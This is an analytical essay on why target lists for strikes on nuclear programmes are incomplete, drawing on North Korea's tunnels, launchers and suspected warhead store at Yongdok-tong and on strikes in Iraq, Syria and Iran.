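- The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote only of "thousands" in 2021.

The estimates fell between 2003 and 2015 even though North Korea kept digging, so they probably cover different kinds of site or rest on different guesses. All of them are more than double the number of sites that private analysts have confirmed, which is about 2,500.

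Park wrote that the US military depended completely on defectors' memories for its information, which might be inaccurate. American forces in Korea would not comment, so his claim may be too strong. But defectors know little even about places where they have worked. The Seattle Times interviewed a man, identified as K, who spent nine years at an underground weapons facility near the Chinese border. Some of his co-workers thought it was for chemical weapons, but the materials were tightly wrapped and he never learned what they were. K could have told an attacker where the facility was, but not what a strike would destroy.

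Satellite images do not fill this gap. According to *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea*, analysts do not know what some confirmed sites are for, and North Korea often carts away the excavated rock that would show how big a site is. An accurate count of tunnels would therefore be of limited use to a planner, who needs to know which ones contain nuclear weapons or missiles.

### How many launchers?

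In 2013 the Pentagon told Congress that North Korea had up to 200 mobile launchers: 100 for short-range Scuds, 50 for medium-range Nodongs and 50 for the longer-range Musudan. Daily NK's *Pentagon* warned that the real numbers could be much lower. South Korea had previously estimated 94: 40 for Scuds, 40 for Nodongs and 14 for the Musudan, according to *'NK has 200 mobile launchers'* (Kim, 2013). By 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the total at "over 200", above the Pentagon's 2013 upper limit. The Musudan failed repeatedly in tests in 2016, and Beyond Parallel has suggested that North Korea may have abandoned it.

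North Korea has since claimed a much larger force. ABC News' *North Korean leader marks the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable missile launchers* reported that in August 2024 the country held a ceremony for 250 new short-range missile launchers, which it said were going to frontline units. If they all worked and replaced none of the old ones, they would have roughly doubled the number of launchers. Joseph Dempsey, a military analyst quoted by KION, said it was unclear whether North Korea had produced enough missiles for them.

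The number of ICBMs that could reach the United States is just as uncertain. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had deployed "10 or fewer". 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) found this surprisingly low. By February 2023, North Korea had shown 17 to 21 apparently complete launchers, and later factory photographs showed at least 27 more under construction. Some of the paraded vehicles may have been mock-ups. North Korea may also build launchers faster than missiles, or the agency may define "deployed" strictly. The agency apparently counted ICBMs as deployed in 2021, then listed none in October 2024.

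The Defense Intelligence Agency's low estimate is also hard to reconcile with the CSIS work. Six to nine ICBM launchers at Sinpung-dong would account for most of the agency's total, yet CSIS also expects ICBMs at Hoejung-ni and possibly at Yongnim. Either some of these bases have few or no ICBMs, or the agency's estimate is too low.

### One store for every warhead?

North Korea has only about 60 warheads, far fewer than it has launchers. If it kept them all in one place, an attacker might not need to find the launchers. In late 2017 American intelligence apparently believed that it did so. Beyond Parallel's *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosives Test Facility* quotes a 2020 book by Ankit Panda, which says the United States assessed that North Korea had "a single storage site" for its warheads and their fissile cores, an underground facility at Yongdok-tong, near Kusong. In 2021 an American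 intelligence official told CNN that the agencies still thought North Korea stored warheads there. The official called it a "suspected" site and, in the quoted remarks, did not say it was the only one.

Yongdok-tong, in a valley 46 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon, is better known as the place where North Korea tests the conventional explosives for its nuclear weapons. According to a South Korean newspaper story quoted in Beyond Parallel's *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosive Test Facility* (2025), American intelligence spent more than three years tracking it down from defectors' testimony before a satellite confirmed the location in early 1997. NTI's *Yongdeok-dong High-Explosive Test Site* adds that reports of test sites at three different places around Kusong probably all refer to this valley, so one site could have been counted as three.

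In 2025 the CSIS researchers examined three places in the valley where sources had reported tunnel entrances:

- At the southern end, two small sheds cut into the hillside may have hidden an entrance, and a UN panel believed in 2023 that there was one. But images from 2002 to 2025 show no heaps of rock or digging equipment, and the researchers could not find the second entrance that important North Korean tunnels almost always have.
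- The place farther up the valley looks like a small quarry.
- The last place does have a tunnel, but the amount of excavated rock suggests a small one, for storage or perhaps for testing explosives.

The images therefore do not confirm a large underground store, but the researchers acknowledge that one could exist, because North Korea could have removed the excavated rock and hidden the entrances. Sixty warheads also need much less room than a brigade of missile launchers, so a small tunnel might be enough. American intelligence may have had intercepted messages or informants' reports that photographs could not confirm.

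The researchers accept that Yongdok-tong probably stores some warheads but doubt that it is the only site. They argue that North Korea has spread its missiles across the country and would need warheads near them. The distances support this. Yongdok-tong is about 31 kilometres from Sinpung-dong but roughly 290 kilometres in a straight line from the missile base at Sangnam-ni in the northeast, and the roads are poor. Still, a leader who worried more about losing control of the weapons than about launching them quickly might have accepted the delay in moving warheads that far, especially when he had only a few of them.

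Direct evidence of other warhead storage sites is weak. A defector who had worked in the military's nuclear and chemical defence bureau said North Korea kept nuclear weapons in tunnels near Yongbyon, but he also claimed it had tested nuclear devices in Russia and Ukraine. Another defector described a storage valley near Anju, but researchers found mostly flat land there.

Even if the 2017 assessment was right, it may be out of date. Estimates cited by 38 North suggest that North Korea had made only 10 to 20 warheads by 2017, which would have been easier to keep in one place than 60. Since 2021 it has also promoted small nuclear weapons for short-range missiles, some of which it intends for units near the South Korean border. Since 2020 North Korean officials have been able to read in Panda's book that the United States thought all their warheads were in one valley, which would be a good reason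 to move some.

Between March 2025 and April 2026, North Korea replaced five explosives-storage buildings at Yongdok-tong with four new ones and added what Daily NK calls a special storage structure. The CSIS researchers had warned that publishing their study might lead North Korea to change its activities there, but ordinary modernisation could also explain the construction.

An attacker who relied on the assessment would need every warhead to be in the valley on the day of the strike. In a crisis, according to the Sinpung-dong report, special units would take warheads to launchers that had left their bases, so the store could be empty within hours of an alert. The site would therefore be most valuable as a target in a surprise peacetime attack. If North Korea had moved just one warhead in ten, six would survive the site's destruction. Even in late 2017, when American intelligence thought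 the warheads were in one place, the Joint Staff told members of Congress that only a ground invasion would be certain to find and destroy every part of the nuclear programme.

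## The Joint Chiefs' 2017 letter on a ground invasion

Two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Ruben Gallego, had asked the defense secretary, James Mattis, about the likely cost of a war with North Korea. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont answered on Mattis's behalf in a letter dated 27 October 2017. Dumont was vice director of the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the sentence that drew the most attention, quoted by The Japan Times, he wrote that a ground invasion was the only way to "locate and destroy — with complete certainty — all components" of the North's nuclear weapons programmes.

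The congressmen published the letter on 4 November. Dumont's sentence implies only that air strikes could not guarantee complete success, though many readers took it to mean that air strikes could not work.

### Where "complete certainty" came from

Dumont put the words about locating and destroying all components in quotation marks. According to the NZ Herald, he did the same with "contain escalation". *Pentagon Responds to Query From Congressmen on a Korean War II* (2017), a blog post that transcribes several paragraphs of the letter, also shows quotation marks around "best-or worst-case casualty estimates". These look like phrases from the questions he was answering, so the standard of complete certainty almost certainly came from the congressmen, not the military. The main evidence is the punctuation. The excerpts from the congressmen's request in a press release by Rep. Ted Lieu's office,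 *Reps. Lieu and Gallego Send Letter Asking Mattis to Provide Casualty Estimates* (2017), cover casualties, retaliation and humanitarian plans, but not certainty.

Lieu had given much the same answer before Dumont replied. In Newsweek's *War with North Korea Would Be 'Unbelievably Bloody'* (2017), published on 5 October, he argued that because American intelligence on North Korea was limited, only a "massive ground invasion" could ensure that all the weapons were found and destroyed. The military had also long expected to send troops to secure the weapons. An article from NDU Press (2015), the National Defense University's publisher, listed this among the tasks of American ground forces in a Korean war.

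In the blog's transcription, after his sentence about an invasion, Dumont offers to discuss the details in a classified briefing. The public therefore has a senior officer's conclusion without the intelligence behind it, and can only infer the reasons.

### Why a search needs soldiers

Unlike pilots, who can hit only the sites on their target list, soldiers can find new sites as they go. Peters (2017), in *A New Approach to Eliminating North Korean Weapons of Mass Destruction Is Needed*, describes the plan the United States developed after the 2003 Iraq war. Ordinary troops would secure a suspected site and wait for specialists, who would detain anyone inside, inventory equipment and materials, and collect documents and computer files. Analysts would use the documents and the prisoners' answers to work out what the site was for and where others were. For example, a delivery log from Yongbyon,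 which bombing could burn or bury, might lead them to a tunnel that no satellite analyst had thought suspicious.

Reconnaissance from the air would also get harder once a war began. Satellites do not cover every valley continuously, mountains block the view from distant aircraft, and North Korean air defences would threaten drones that flew closer.

Soldiers are also better than bombs at dealing with nuclear material. Bombing a centrifuge hall stops the centrifuges from enriching uranium, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium remain usable even if a roof falls on them. An explosion might scatter some of the material and contaminate the area, or leave sealed containers under the rubble for North Korean crews to dig out. Troops who control the site can count the material, pack it and take it away.

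The phrase "all components" covers centrifuge plants, workshops and stocks of nuclear material as well as finished warheads, which makes the task much larger. Dumont's answer is therefore consistent with the reported American assessment from about the same time that all the warheads were at Yongdok-tong. Even if that assessment was right, destroying the warheads would have left North Korea with the means to make more.

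### What penetrating bombs can reach

Dumont referred to weapons in "deeply buried, underground facilities". The largest American conventional bomb for such targets is the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which weighs about 13.6 tonnes. Most of that weight is a steel case that drives the bomb into the ground before about 2.4 tonnes of explosive detonates. Public sources usually give its penetration depth as about 60 metres, but this depends heavily on the material. In very strong reinforced concrete, the commonly quoted figure is less than 10 metres.

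A level tunnel driven into a hillside that rises at 30 degrees has 60 metres of rock overhead after only about 100 metres. The shock from an explosion travels farther than the bomb itself, and a second bomb can follow the first down the same hole, but both help only if the attacker knows roughly where the hall is inside the mountain. Satellite images can show an entrance, but not whether the tunnel behind it turns left or right.

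Closing an entrance is much easier than destroying a hall. Smaller bombs can bring down the rock around the opening, and an attacker can hit the power lines and ventilation shafts. A blocked entrance could trap a mobile launcher for hours or days, which may be very useful in a war if aircraft can watch the entrance and bomb it again. But whatever is in the hall may survive, and North Korean crews could dig it out or use a second entrance that the attacker had not found.

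The number of heavy penetrator bombs that can be dropped at once is another limit. Only the B-2 bomber carries the GBU-57 in service, and each aircraft can take two. The US Air Force had 20 B-2s in 2017, so it could have dropped 40 in one wave only if every aircraft had been fit to fly. Most of the North's known underground sites would not need such a large bomb, but an attacker unsure which tunnels mattered could easily use up 40 on the wrong ones.

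A nuclear weapon that exploded a few metres underground could crush much deeper tunnels. It would also throw radioactive debris into the air, and the attacker would still have to know where to aim it.

### How many troops, and for how long

The most detailed public estimate of the forces needed to search North Korea is from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. *Closing the Strategy-Policy Gap in Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bonds, Larson and colleagues, 2014) gives a best estimate of 188,000 US ground troops to seize, secure and search the key sites and protect the supply routes if the North Korean government collapsed. The number fell to 73,000 if the remnants of the North's military posed little risk, and rose to 273,000 if the threat was high.

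They also calculated how many large sites the US Army could handle at once. In the most dangerous conditions, all 33 of its active combat brigades could cover 23 sites, at about 1.4 brigades each. Under the Army's normal rotation, with one brigade in three deployed, it could cover only eight. In a less dangerous setting, the same third of the force could cover 34. The amount of resistance therefore affects the number of brigades needed at least as much as the number of sites does.

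*The Collapse of North Korea* (Bennett and Lind, 2011) gives a much smaller figure. Its table, reproduced by the Asan Institute in Seoul, allots 3,000 to 10,000 soldiers to eliminating weapons of mass destruction. But Bennett and Lind assumed a relatively benign collapse, and they counted another 180,000 to 312,000 soldiers separately for keeping order. That second group probably includes many of the troops whom Bonds and colleagues would post around weapons sites. Bennett and Lind's total, which also covers border control, disarmament and some combat, is 263,000 to 405,500. They warned that the requirements would grow if the collapse followed a war.

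Another RAND study, quoted in ROK Drop's *Rand Report Claims 150,000 US Troops Needed In North Korea*, called for 150,000 American troops on top of those already stationed there. If those are the 28,500 Americans in South Korea, the total is about 178,500, close to the estimate by Bonds and colleagues. Both figures come from RAND, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

These figures are not estimates of the size of the invasion in Dumont's letter, because the analysts assumed the government had already fallen, and Bonds and colleagues explicitly excluded large-scale combat against an intact army. North Korea's army has about a million soldiers, and an invader would have to defeat or bypass much of it before specialists could begin a systematic search.

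Public estimates of the time needed are weaker. Peters thought it might take "days or even weeks" to gain access to all the sites, even after a collapse. Brookings' *North Korea collapse scenarios* criticises calculations of total troop numbers for ignoring how long an army would take to spread out and establish control.

An invasion force could run short of specialists before it ran short of infantry. According to Peters, the United States had two nuclear disablement teams ready to deploy in 2017. These teams examine nuclear facilities and sensitive materials, while a different organisation makes live warheads safe. The 1999 inspection of Kumchang-ri took three days, with the North Koreans cooperating and the tunnels empty. At that pace, two teams would need 150 days to inspect 100 sites, and more than ten years to inspect the 2,500 known underground sites. Ordinary soldiers could rule out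 many sites by looking inside, and South Korean specialists would share the work. Even so, 150 days would give North Korea ample time to move a warhead out of a tunnel due to be inspected late.

### How people read the letter

On the day the letter appeared, sixteen members of Congress, all military veterans, issued a statement organised by Lieu. They wrote in *Rep Lieu Leads 16 Veteran Member Statement on Dangers of Ground Invasion* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs had "now confirmed" that an invasion was the only way to destroy the North's nuclear arsenal. They concluded that there were "no good military options". Senator Dianne Feinstein, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the letter "the most bleak assessment", according to the Associated Press's *'Bleak' assessment of toll of destroying North Korea nukes* (2017).

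The sixteen had left out "complete certainty". So did some journalists, including those at VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Others kept the qualification, as the BBC did with the word "totally" in its headline *Joint Chiefs say invasion 'only way' to totally disarm N Korea*.

Gallego and Lieu stretched the claim further when they answered Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had argued for attacking North Korea. In their article, reposted in World Beyond War's *It Is Not Time to Bomb North Korea*, they wrote that the Defense Department had told them a ground invasion "would be necessary to destroy" Kim Jong Un's nuclear sites. Dumont did not write that, and it is not true of many sites. The centrifuge halls at Yongbyon and Kangson are above ground, and aircraft could have destroyed them without a ground invasion.

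The veterans also overstated what the letter said about chemical weapons. They wrote that the Joint Chiefs had "no reason to believe" North Korea would resist using its biological and chemical stockpiles. In the passage The Japan Times quoted, Dumont said that whether the North would use chemical weapons "remains an open question".

None of this defeats their case against a war. They could argue that even a successful air campaign would leave Seoul exposed to North Korean artillery. A Congressional Research Service report, which The Japan Times also cited, gave estimates of 30,000 to 300,000 deaths in the first days of fighting, even if only conventional weapons were used. Gallego and Lieu added that trying to destroy the arsenal would pressure Kim to use his nuclear weapons before he lost them. He would face that pressure whether or not the attacker's target list was complete, since he would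 not know how good it was.

Dumont implied that an invasion could provide the certainty that bombing could not, which is a substantial claim and probably too strong. His point about bombing is largely a truism. No military operation offers complete certainty, so an officer asked about certainty has to say that bombing would fall short. If the congressmen had asked whether air strikes could destroy most of the North's ability to enrich uranium, the answer might have been quite different.

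The letter is best read as being about disarming strikes. It does not address strikes meant only to set back production by a few years or destroy a particular plant. The Trump administration reportedly continued to consider limited action. Some time after Dumont wrote, Sen. Heinrich objected to reports of a "bloody nose" plan (Sen. Heinrich's office, *Heinrich Raises Serious Concerns Over Reports of Preemptive Bloody Nose Strategy*). Such a strike would be meant to frighten North Korea rather than disarm it, so an incomplete target list would not be a reason against it.

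A strike meant only to delay a nuclear program, rather than disarm the country, is however riskier against North Korea than against a country that has not yet built a bomb. In a country without nuclear weapons, centrifuges that the strike misses can resume work later. North Korea already had nuclear weapons in 2017 and could have fired any that the strike missed.

### Could an invasion provide complete certainty?

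An invasion would improve the odds of finding hidden sites. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq found important nuclear sites that the planners of the bombing had not known about, and soldiers in control of North Korea could search anywhere. But Peters judged that even the established plan for securing the weapons after a collapse "would likely fail", because the number of uncharacterised suspect facilities was daunting and too few people had the right training. 38 North's *The WMD Challenges Posed by a Collapse of North Korea* (2015) adds that the United States and its allies did not know precisely where key storage sites were.

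The searchers would also have needed to know when they had found every warhead. Outside estimates of the North's warheads in 2017 ran from about 10 to as many as 60, so troops who found 20 could not have told whether they had all of them or a third. They would have needed production records and some way to check that the records had not been falsified. One way would have been to compare how much plutonium and enriched uranium the plants had made with how much the soldiers had recovered. But such accounts always have a margin of error, and with dozens of weapons' worth of material, an error of a few per cent could equal enough material for a bomb.

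North Korean forces could disperse or fire warheads during the fighting, before searchers found them, or smuggle material abroad, where occupying soldiers could not look for it. North Korean engineers would still know how to build a bomb even if the soldiers seized the existing weapons and material.

China could close part of North Korea to the search. Peters thought it might send troops across the border to hold back refugees and seize weapons sites in the area they occupied. That area could include the missile base at Sinpung-dong. China might share what its troops found there, share it late or keep it to itself. The NZ Herald reports that Dumont allowed for "opposition from China or Russia", though he thought both might cooperate. If China kept the documents from one important site, the Americans and South Koreans could lose the clues to several others.

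## What strikes and wars in Iraq, Syria and Iran revealed about target lists

Planners can rarely check a target list against the actual sites, because only the government under attack knows them all. Iraq is the best exception, because UN inspectors searched it after the 1991 war and an occupying army searched it after 2003. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria and the bombing of Iran since June 2025 allow only partial comparisons. Still, Syria is the clearest example of a programme that depended on one building, and Iran is the clearest example of one whose most important material has gone missing.

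### Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991

On 16 January 1991, just before the bombing of Iraq began, American air planners had two nuclear targets on their list: the research complex at Al Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. They had eight by the end of the war. By the end of October, inspectors had uncovered 21 facilities, 16 of which they described as main ones. These counts come from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study by civilian and military analysts. The planners had missed at least 13 of the 21 facilities.

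At the end of February 1991, the Defense Intelligence Agency rated five of the eight nuclear targets in Iraq destroyed, two damaged and one still operational. Wartime damage reports like this one covered only the sites on the target list, so they did not show that the list itself was mostly wrong.

For some of the missing sites, the planners knew the location but not the function. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already in the military's catalogue of foreign installations. Iraq was building plants at both sites for electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium-235 from uranium-238. Each plant could have made 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough between them for about one weapon annually. The planners added Tarmiya to the target list during the war as a suspected nuclear site. Aircraft also bombed Ash Sharqat, which was 85 per cent complete, but the planners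 suspected it was a missile facility. They added Al Atheer, where Iraq was designing the weapon itself, only in the last days of the war.

An earlier air raid had made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to find, and so made the next target list harder to compile. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq then switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and pursued three enrichment methods at once, at sites it could disperse, disguise and harden. Western governments believed the programme was mostly dormant until the late 1980s. Historians still argue over whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or prompted a more determined effort to build one.

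Dropping more bombs did not make up for the missing information. Coalition aircraft and cruise missiles made about 280 strikes on Iraq's electricity system, and nearly 88 per cent of its generating capacity was damaged or cut off from the grid. They made about 970 strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical targets, but the U.S. Air Force survey concluded that the campaign had only "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for atomic weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, since the planners wanted to shut off the power for a few weeks but end the nuclear programme for good. But power stations are also large, few and impossible to move, whereas the Iraqis carried nuclear fuel and important machinery out of installations such as Al Tuwaitha once the war began and left them in nearby fields.

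Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme because the ceasefire terms let them demand access that no intelligence agency had ever had. They obtained conclusive evidence that Iraq was developing an implosion bomb for a missile only on their sixth visit, in late September 1991, when a team found the programme's own documents. Iraqi soldiers held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. American officials quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* said that key equipment had survived the air attacks and that Iraq was hiding it from the inspectors. By mid-1992 the inspectors had nonetheless destroyed more of the nuclear and missile programmes than the bombing had.

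The inspectors' own list was incomplete too. When the survey appeared in 1993, they had been unable to confirm that Iraq had produced any biological weapons. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The number of chemical sites was also unsettled. The US congressional auditor GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* notes that the CIA counted 34 sites suspected of links to Iraq's chemical programme in 1996, while UN teams had carried out chemical inspections at more than 60 places. Some of those places may not have had weapons, but the gap suggests that two groups with good access can disagree for years.

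The ratio of two sites in 21 does not transfer to North Korea, because American planners had about five months to prepare for war with Iraq, whereas governments have studied North Korea's nuclear programme for decades, with much better satellites. The pattern of errors is more relevant. In Iraq, the planners could locate buildings without knowing their function, and a long quiet period turned out to be concealment.

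### The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scuds

Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles during the war, nearly all at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Before the war, planners expected Iraq to fire first from its 28 known fixed launchers in the west of the country. If Iraq turned to mobile launchers, they expected crews to need several hours to prepare each missile and to give off signals that aircraft could detect. They did not expect decoys to complicate the search much.

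All three assumptions were wrong. Iraq never used the fixed launchers. They drew the opening attacks while the mobile launchers were hidden in places the planners had not identified. The crews cut their preparation times, stayed off the radio and scattered decoys around the launch areas. UN observers later found that, even on the ground, they could not tell the best decoys from a real launcher at more than about 25 yards.

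In late 1990, before the war, the US Air Force tested several types of strike aircraft against a real Scud launcher at night. Even with its exact coordinates, crews found it nearly impossible to pick out with their infrared sensors, especially when the missile was lying flat. During the war, they usually had much less information. Strike aircraft crews saw a Scud being launched on 42 occasions, but in only eight cases did they find the target well enough to drop a weapon, according to a passage from the survey's summary volume in Frontline's *weapons*.

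The U.S. Air Force survey counted about 1,460 strikes on missile-related targets. Nearly half hit fixed launchers or possible hiding places such as road culverts, about 30 per cent hit factories and support sites, and only about 215 were reported as attacks on mobile launchers. About 1,000 more patrols searched for Scuds but bombed other targets. *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a total of 2,493 sorties, probably because it includes these patrols and supporting flights, which the survey did not count as strikes.

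Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground claimed about ten more. Before the war, American intelligence had estimated that Iraq had only about 35. The survey could not confirm any of the aircrews' claims.

Commanders announced lower figures during the war, saying that aircraft had knocked out 30 fixed launchers and 16 mobile ones, according to Time. On 30 January 1991 the American command showed reporters a video of what it said were at least three, and possibly seven, mobile launchers, but the vehicles were most likely fuel trucks.

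After the war, Iraq declared 19 mobile launchers. UN teams destroyed ten and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. If the declaration was complete, the coalition had not destroyed any. But the American estimate was about 35, which would leave some 16 unaccounted for. Bombs may have destroyed some of those, and Iraq may have hidden others. According to the survey, aircraft and special forces might have destroyed a handful. Two years after Iraq's defeat, with inspectors in the country, analysts still could not determine how many launchers the coalition had destroyed.

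The hunt probably had some effect. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week and 55 in the remaining 36 days, so the daily rate fell from 4.7 to 1.5. Crews that expect aircraft overhead have to hide more and fire less. But Iraq may also have been saving missiles, and in the last eight days the rate rose back to about that of the second week. On 25 February, one warhead hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers.

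Cutting launches by two-thirds is a real achievement against conventional missiles, but it would be little comfort if the missiles were nuclear. In 1991 aircrews also relied heavily on the flash of a launch to find launchers, which would be too late to stop a nuclear missile. North Korea also has far more launchers than Iraq had. But The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is* (2020) points out that American air power has advanced greatly since 1991. Drones, for example, can now watch a road for many hours where air defences allow it. The lesson from 1991 that is probably least outdated is that commanders who are told most launchers have been destroyed should ask how the losses were counted.

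### Iraq in 2003

American intelligence made the opposite mistake in an October 2002 estimate. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. The commission that later investigated the failure found that analysts were inclined to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of hidden work, partly because they had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991.

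In September 2002 the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate tried to estimate how much the United States knew about Iraq's weapons programmes. Its estimates ranged from nothing to about 75 per cent, depending on the part of the programme. Officials who wanted a war took the gaps as evidence of a large hidden programme. The gaps could also have been a reason for caution, since intelligence agencies may know little about a programme because there is nothing to find.

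Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his teams had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. By early May, the Washington Post reported, searchers had visited all but two of the 19 top-priority sites on the American list without finding the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the later search, concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, supporting the inspectors' finding. The group found some old chemical munitions but no militarily significant stockpile.

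Many of the suspicions were based on a building's past use. A factory that had made weapons material in the 1980s was still suspect in 2002, and any repair looked like a restart of that work. Iraq encouraged these suspicions by obstructing inspectors for years. Behaviour that looked like hiding was partly bluff, because Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. As at Kumchang-ri, people who entered the sites could correct the error, and in Iraq some had done so before the war.

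North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, so its programme certainly exists, unlike the one Iraq was thought to have in 2003. But a planner could still wrongly conclude that particular buildings are part of it, especially at places such as Kusong, where the public evidence is thin. A false alarm is also harder to correct when the programme is real, because an attacker who finds nothing in one tunnel can reasonably suppose that the weapons are in the next one.

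### One reactor in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials said the following April that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and of the same type as the one at Yongbyon. Construction had begun in 2001. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, partly because the Syrians had hidden its shape with false walls and a roof. It had never run, so it gave off no heat. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed that it was a reactor.

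Analysts had therefore missed the reactor's purpose for about six years, and they learned it through a breach of Syrian security rather than better satellite imagery. The raid still achieved its aim, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor.

A programme that depends on one building favours an attacker because the target list needs only one entry. Syria could not make plutonium without a reactor, which takes years to build and is hard to move. Syria's reactor stood above ground, away from any city, and had not started up, so bombing it would not spread radioactive fission products. Syria also had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. The attackers did not need to find the rest of the programme, because without the reactor any hidden reprocessing plant would have had no spent fuel to process.

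Syria's nuclear programme probably had other parts besides the reactor. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a reprocessing plant. President George W. Bush gave that as a reason for declining Israel's request to bomb it. Israel then bombed it, acting on the first judgment. The IAEA suspected that three other sites were linked to the reactor, but Syria kept inspectors away from them for years. In September 2025, eighteen years after the raid and with its investigation still open, the IAEA reported that samples from one of the sites contained processed uranium.

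The IAEA also got access to the bombed site too late for it to be of much use. Syria cleared the rubble within weeks and put up a new building on top. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles, but the agency did not formally conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

Destroying a single site may not end a programme. After the Osirak strike, Iraq had money and ten years before the next war, and used them to build a programme with many sites. Syria was poorer and fell into civil war in 2011, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting halt to its programme was due to the raid.

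North Korea came closest to Syria's position in 1994, when its known plutonium work was at Yongbyon and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Even then, a raid on the reactor would have left intact any plutonium the North had already separated. Today, no single building is as important to North Korea's program as the reactor was to Syria's.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran had the best-documented nuclear programme of any country attacked so far. Inspectors had worked for years in the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, so planners knew where they were, how they were laid out and roughly what was in them. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest penetrating bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles hit Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium and had dug extensive tunnels. The United States reportedly did not use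 the penetrating bombs at Isfahan because the tunnels were too deep for them.

By November 2026 the outside world knew less about Iran's nuclear programme than it had before the bombing began. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. The agency wrote that its lack of information about Iran's enriched uranium was "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

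The most important missing item is the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that UN experts estimate the amount at more than 970 pounds, or about 440 kilograms. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons. As uranium hexafluoride, it would weigh around 650 kilograms, not counting the cylinders, and one van could carry it.

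Some of Iran's enriched uranium may not have moved at all. Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan. But satellites had photographed a line of trucks outside Fordow three days before the American attack, and Iran had told the agency it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Grossi was describing only part of the stock, and nobody has counted the cylinders since the attack.

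The missing uranium also means that an attacker who has destroyed every large enrichment hall still has to look for a much smaller plant. At the rate Hecker calculated for Yongbyon, making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, it takes roughly 60 units. A hundred centrifuges as good as the ones the North Koreans described could do that in about two months, and they would fit in a room of around 50 square metres. This idealised calculation leaves out start-up problems and the work of turning the gas into metal.

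#### The plant that Iran declared the day before the war

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, in the November report seen by Reuters, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnel network, which was among the targets, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

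If the attackers had waited one more day, inspectors might have learned where the plant was. Iran might also have refused them entry or shown them an empty hall. Even so, the attackers gave up their best chance of locating the plant, and they have not had another.

#### Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad

The best-known suspected site is Pickaxe Mountain, a granite ridge little more than a mile from Natanz, with tunnels as much as 100 metres down. Iran has said since 2020 that it intended to do nuclear-related work there, and it has kept the IAEA out. The Americans did not bomb it in June 2025. Since then, people with different sources have described it in quite different ways:

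- On 4 July 2026 Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported activity there in satellite images, while Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow showed little movement.
- On 21 July Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, wrote that Western intelligence had tracked centrifuges moving in since autumn 2025. An attack would need proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of American penetrating bombs and aiming accurate to within metres.
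- On 22 July Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Israel believed there were thousands of them and had told the United States so.
- On 9 September Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work in 2026 than at any earlier time in the site's history.
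- On 26 November President Trump said that the United States would "definitely" hit the mountain if it attacked again, but had not recently seen "any real activity" there.

Iran says there is no nuclear work at the site. Trump's remark and Bermudez's finding can both be right if Trump meant nuclear activity, or if work had slowed by late November. The claim about centrifuges is the most important and the hardest to check. It comes from a government that has bombed Iran and may want to do so again, though that does not make it false. If it is true, either the June 2025 strikes missed thousands of machines or Iran built thousands within a few months. The first explanation is plausible because Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to its centrifuge production records in 2021, so the agency had lost count of the machines well before the war.

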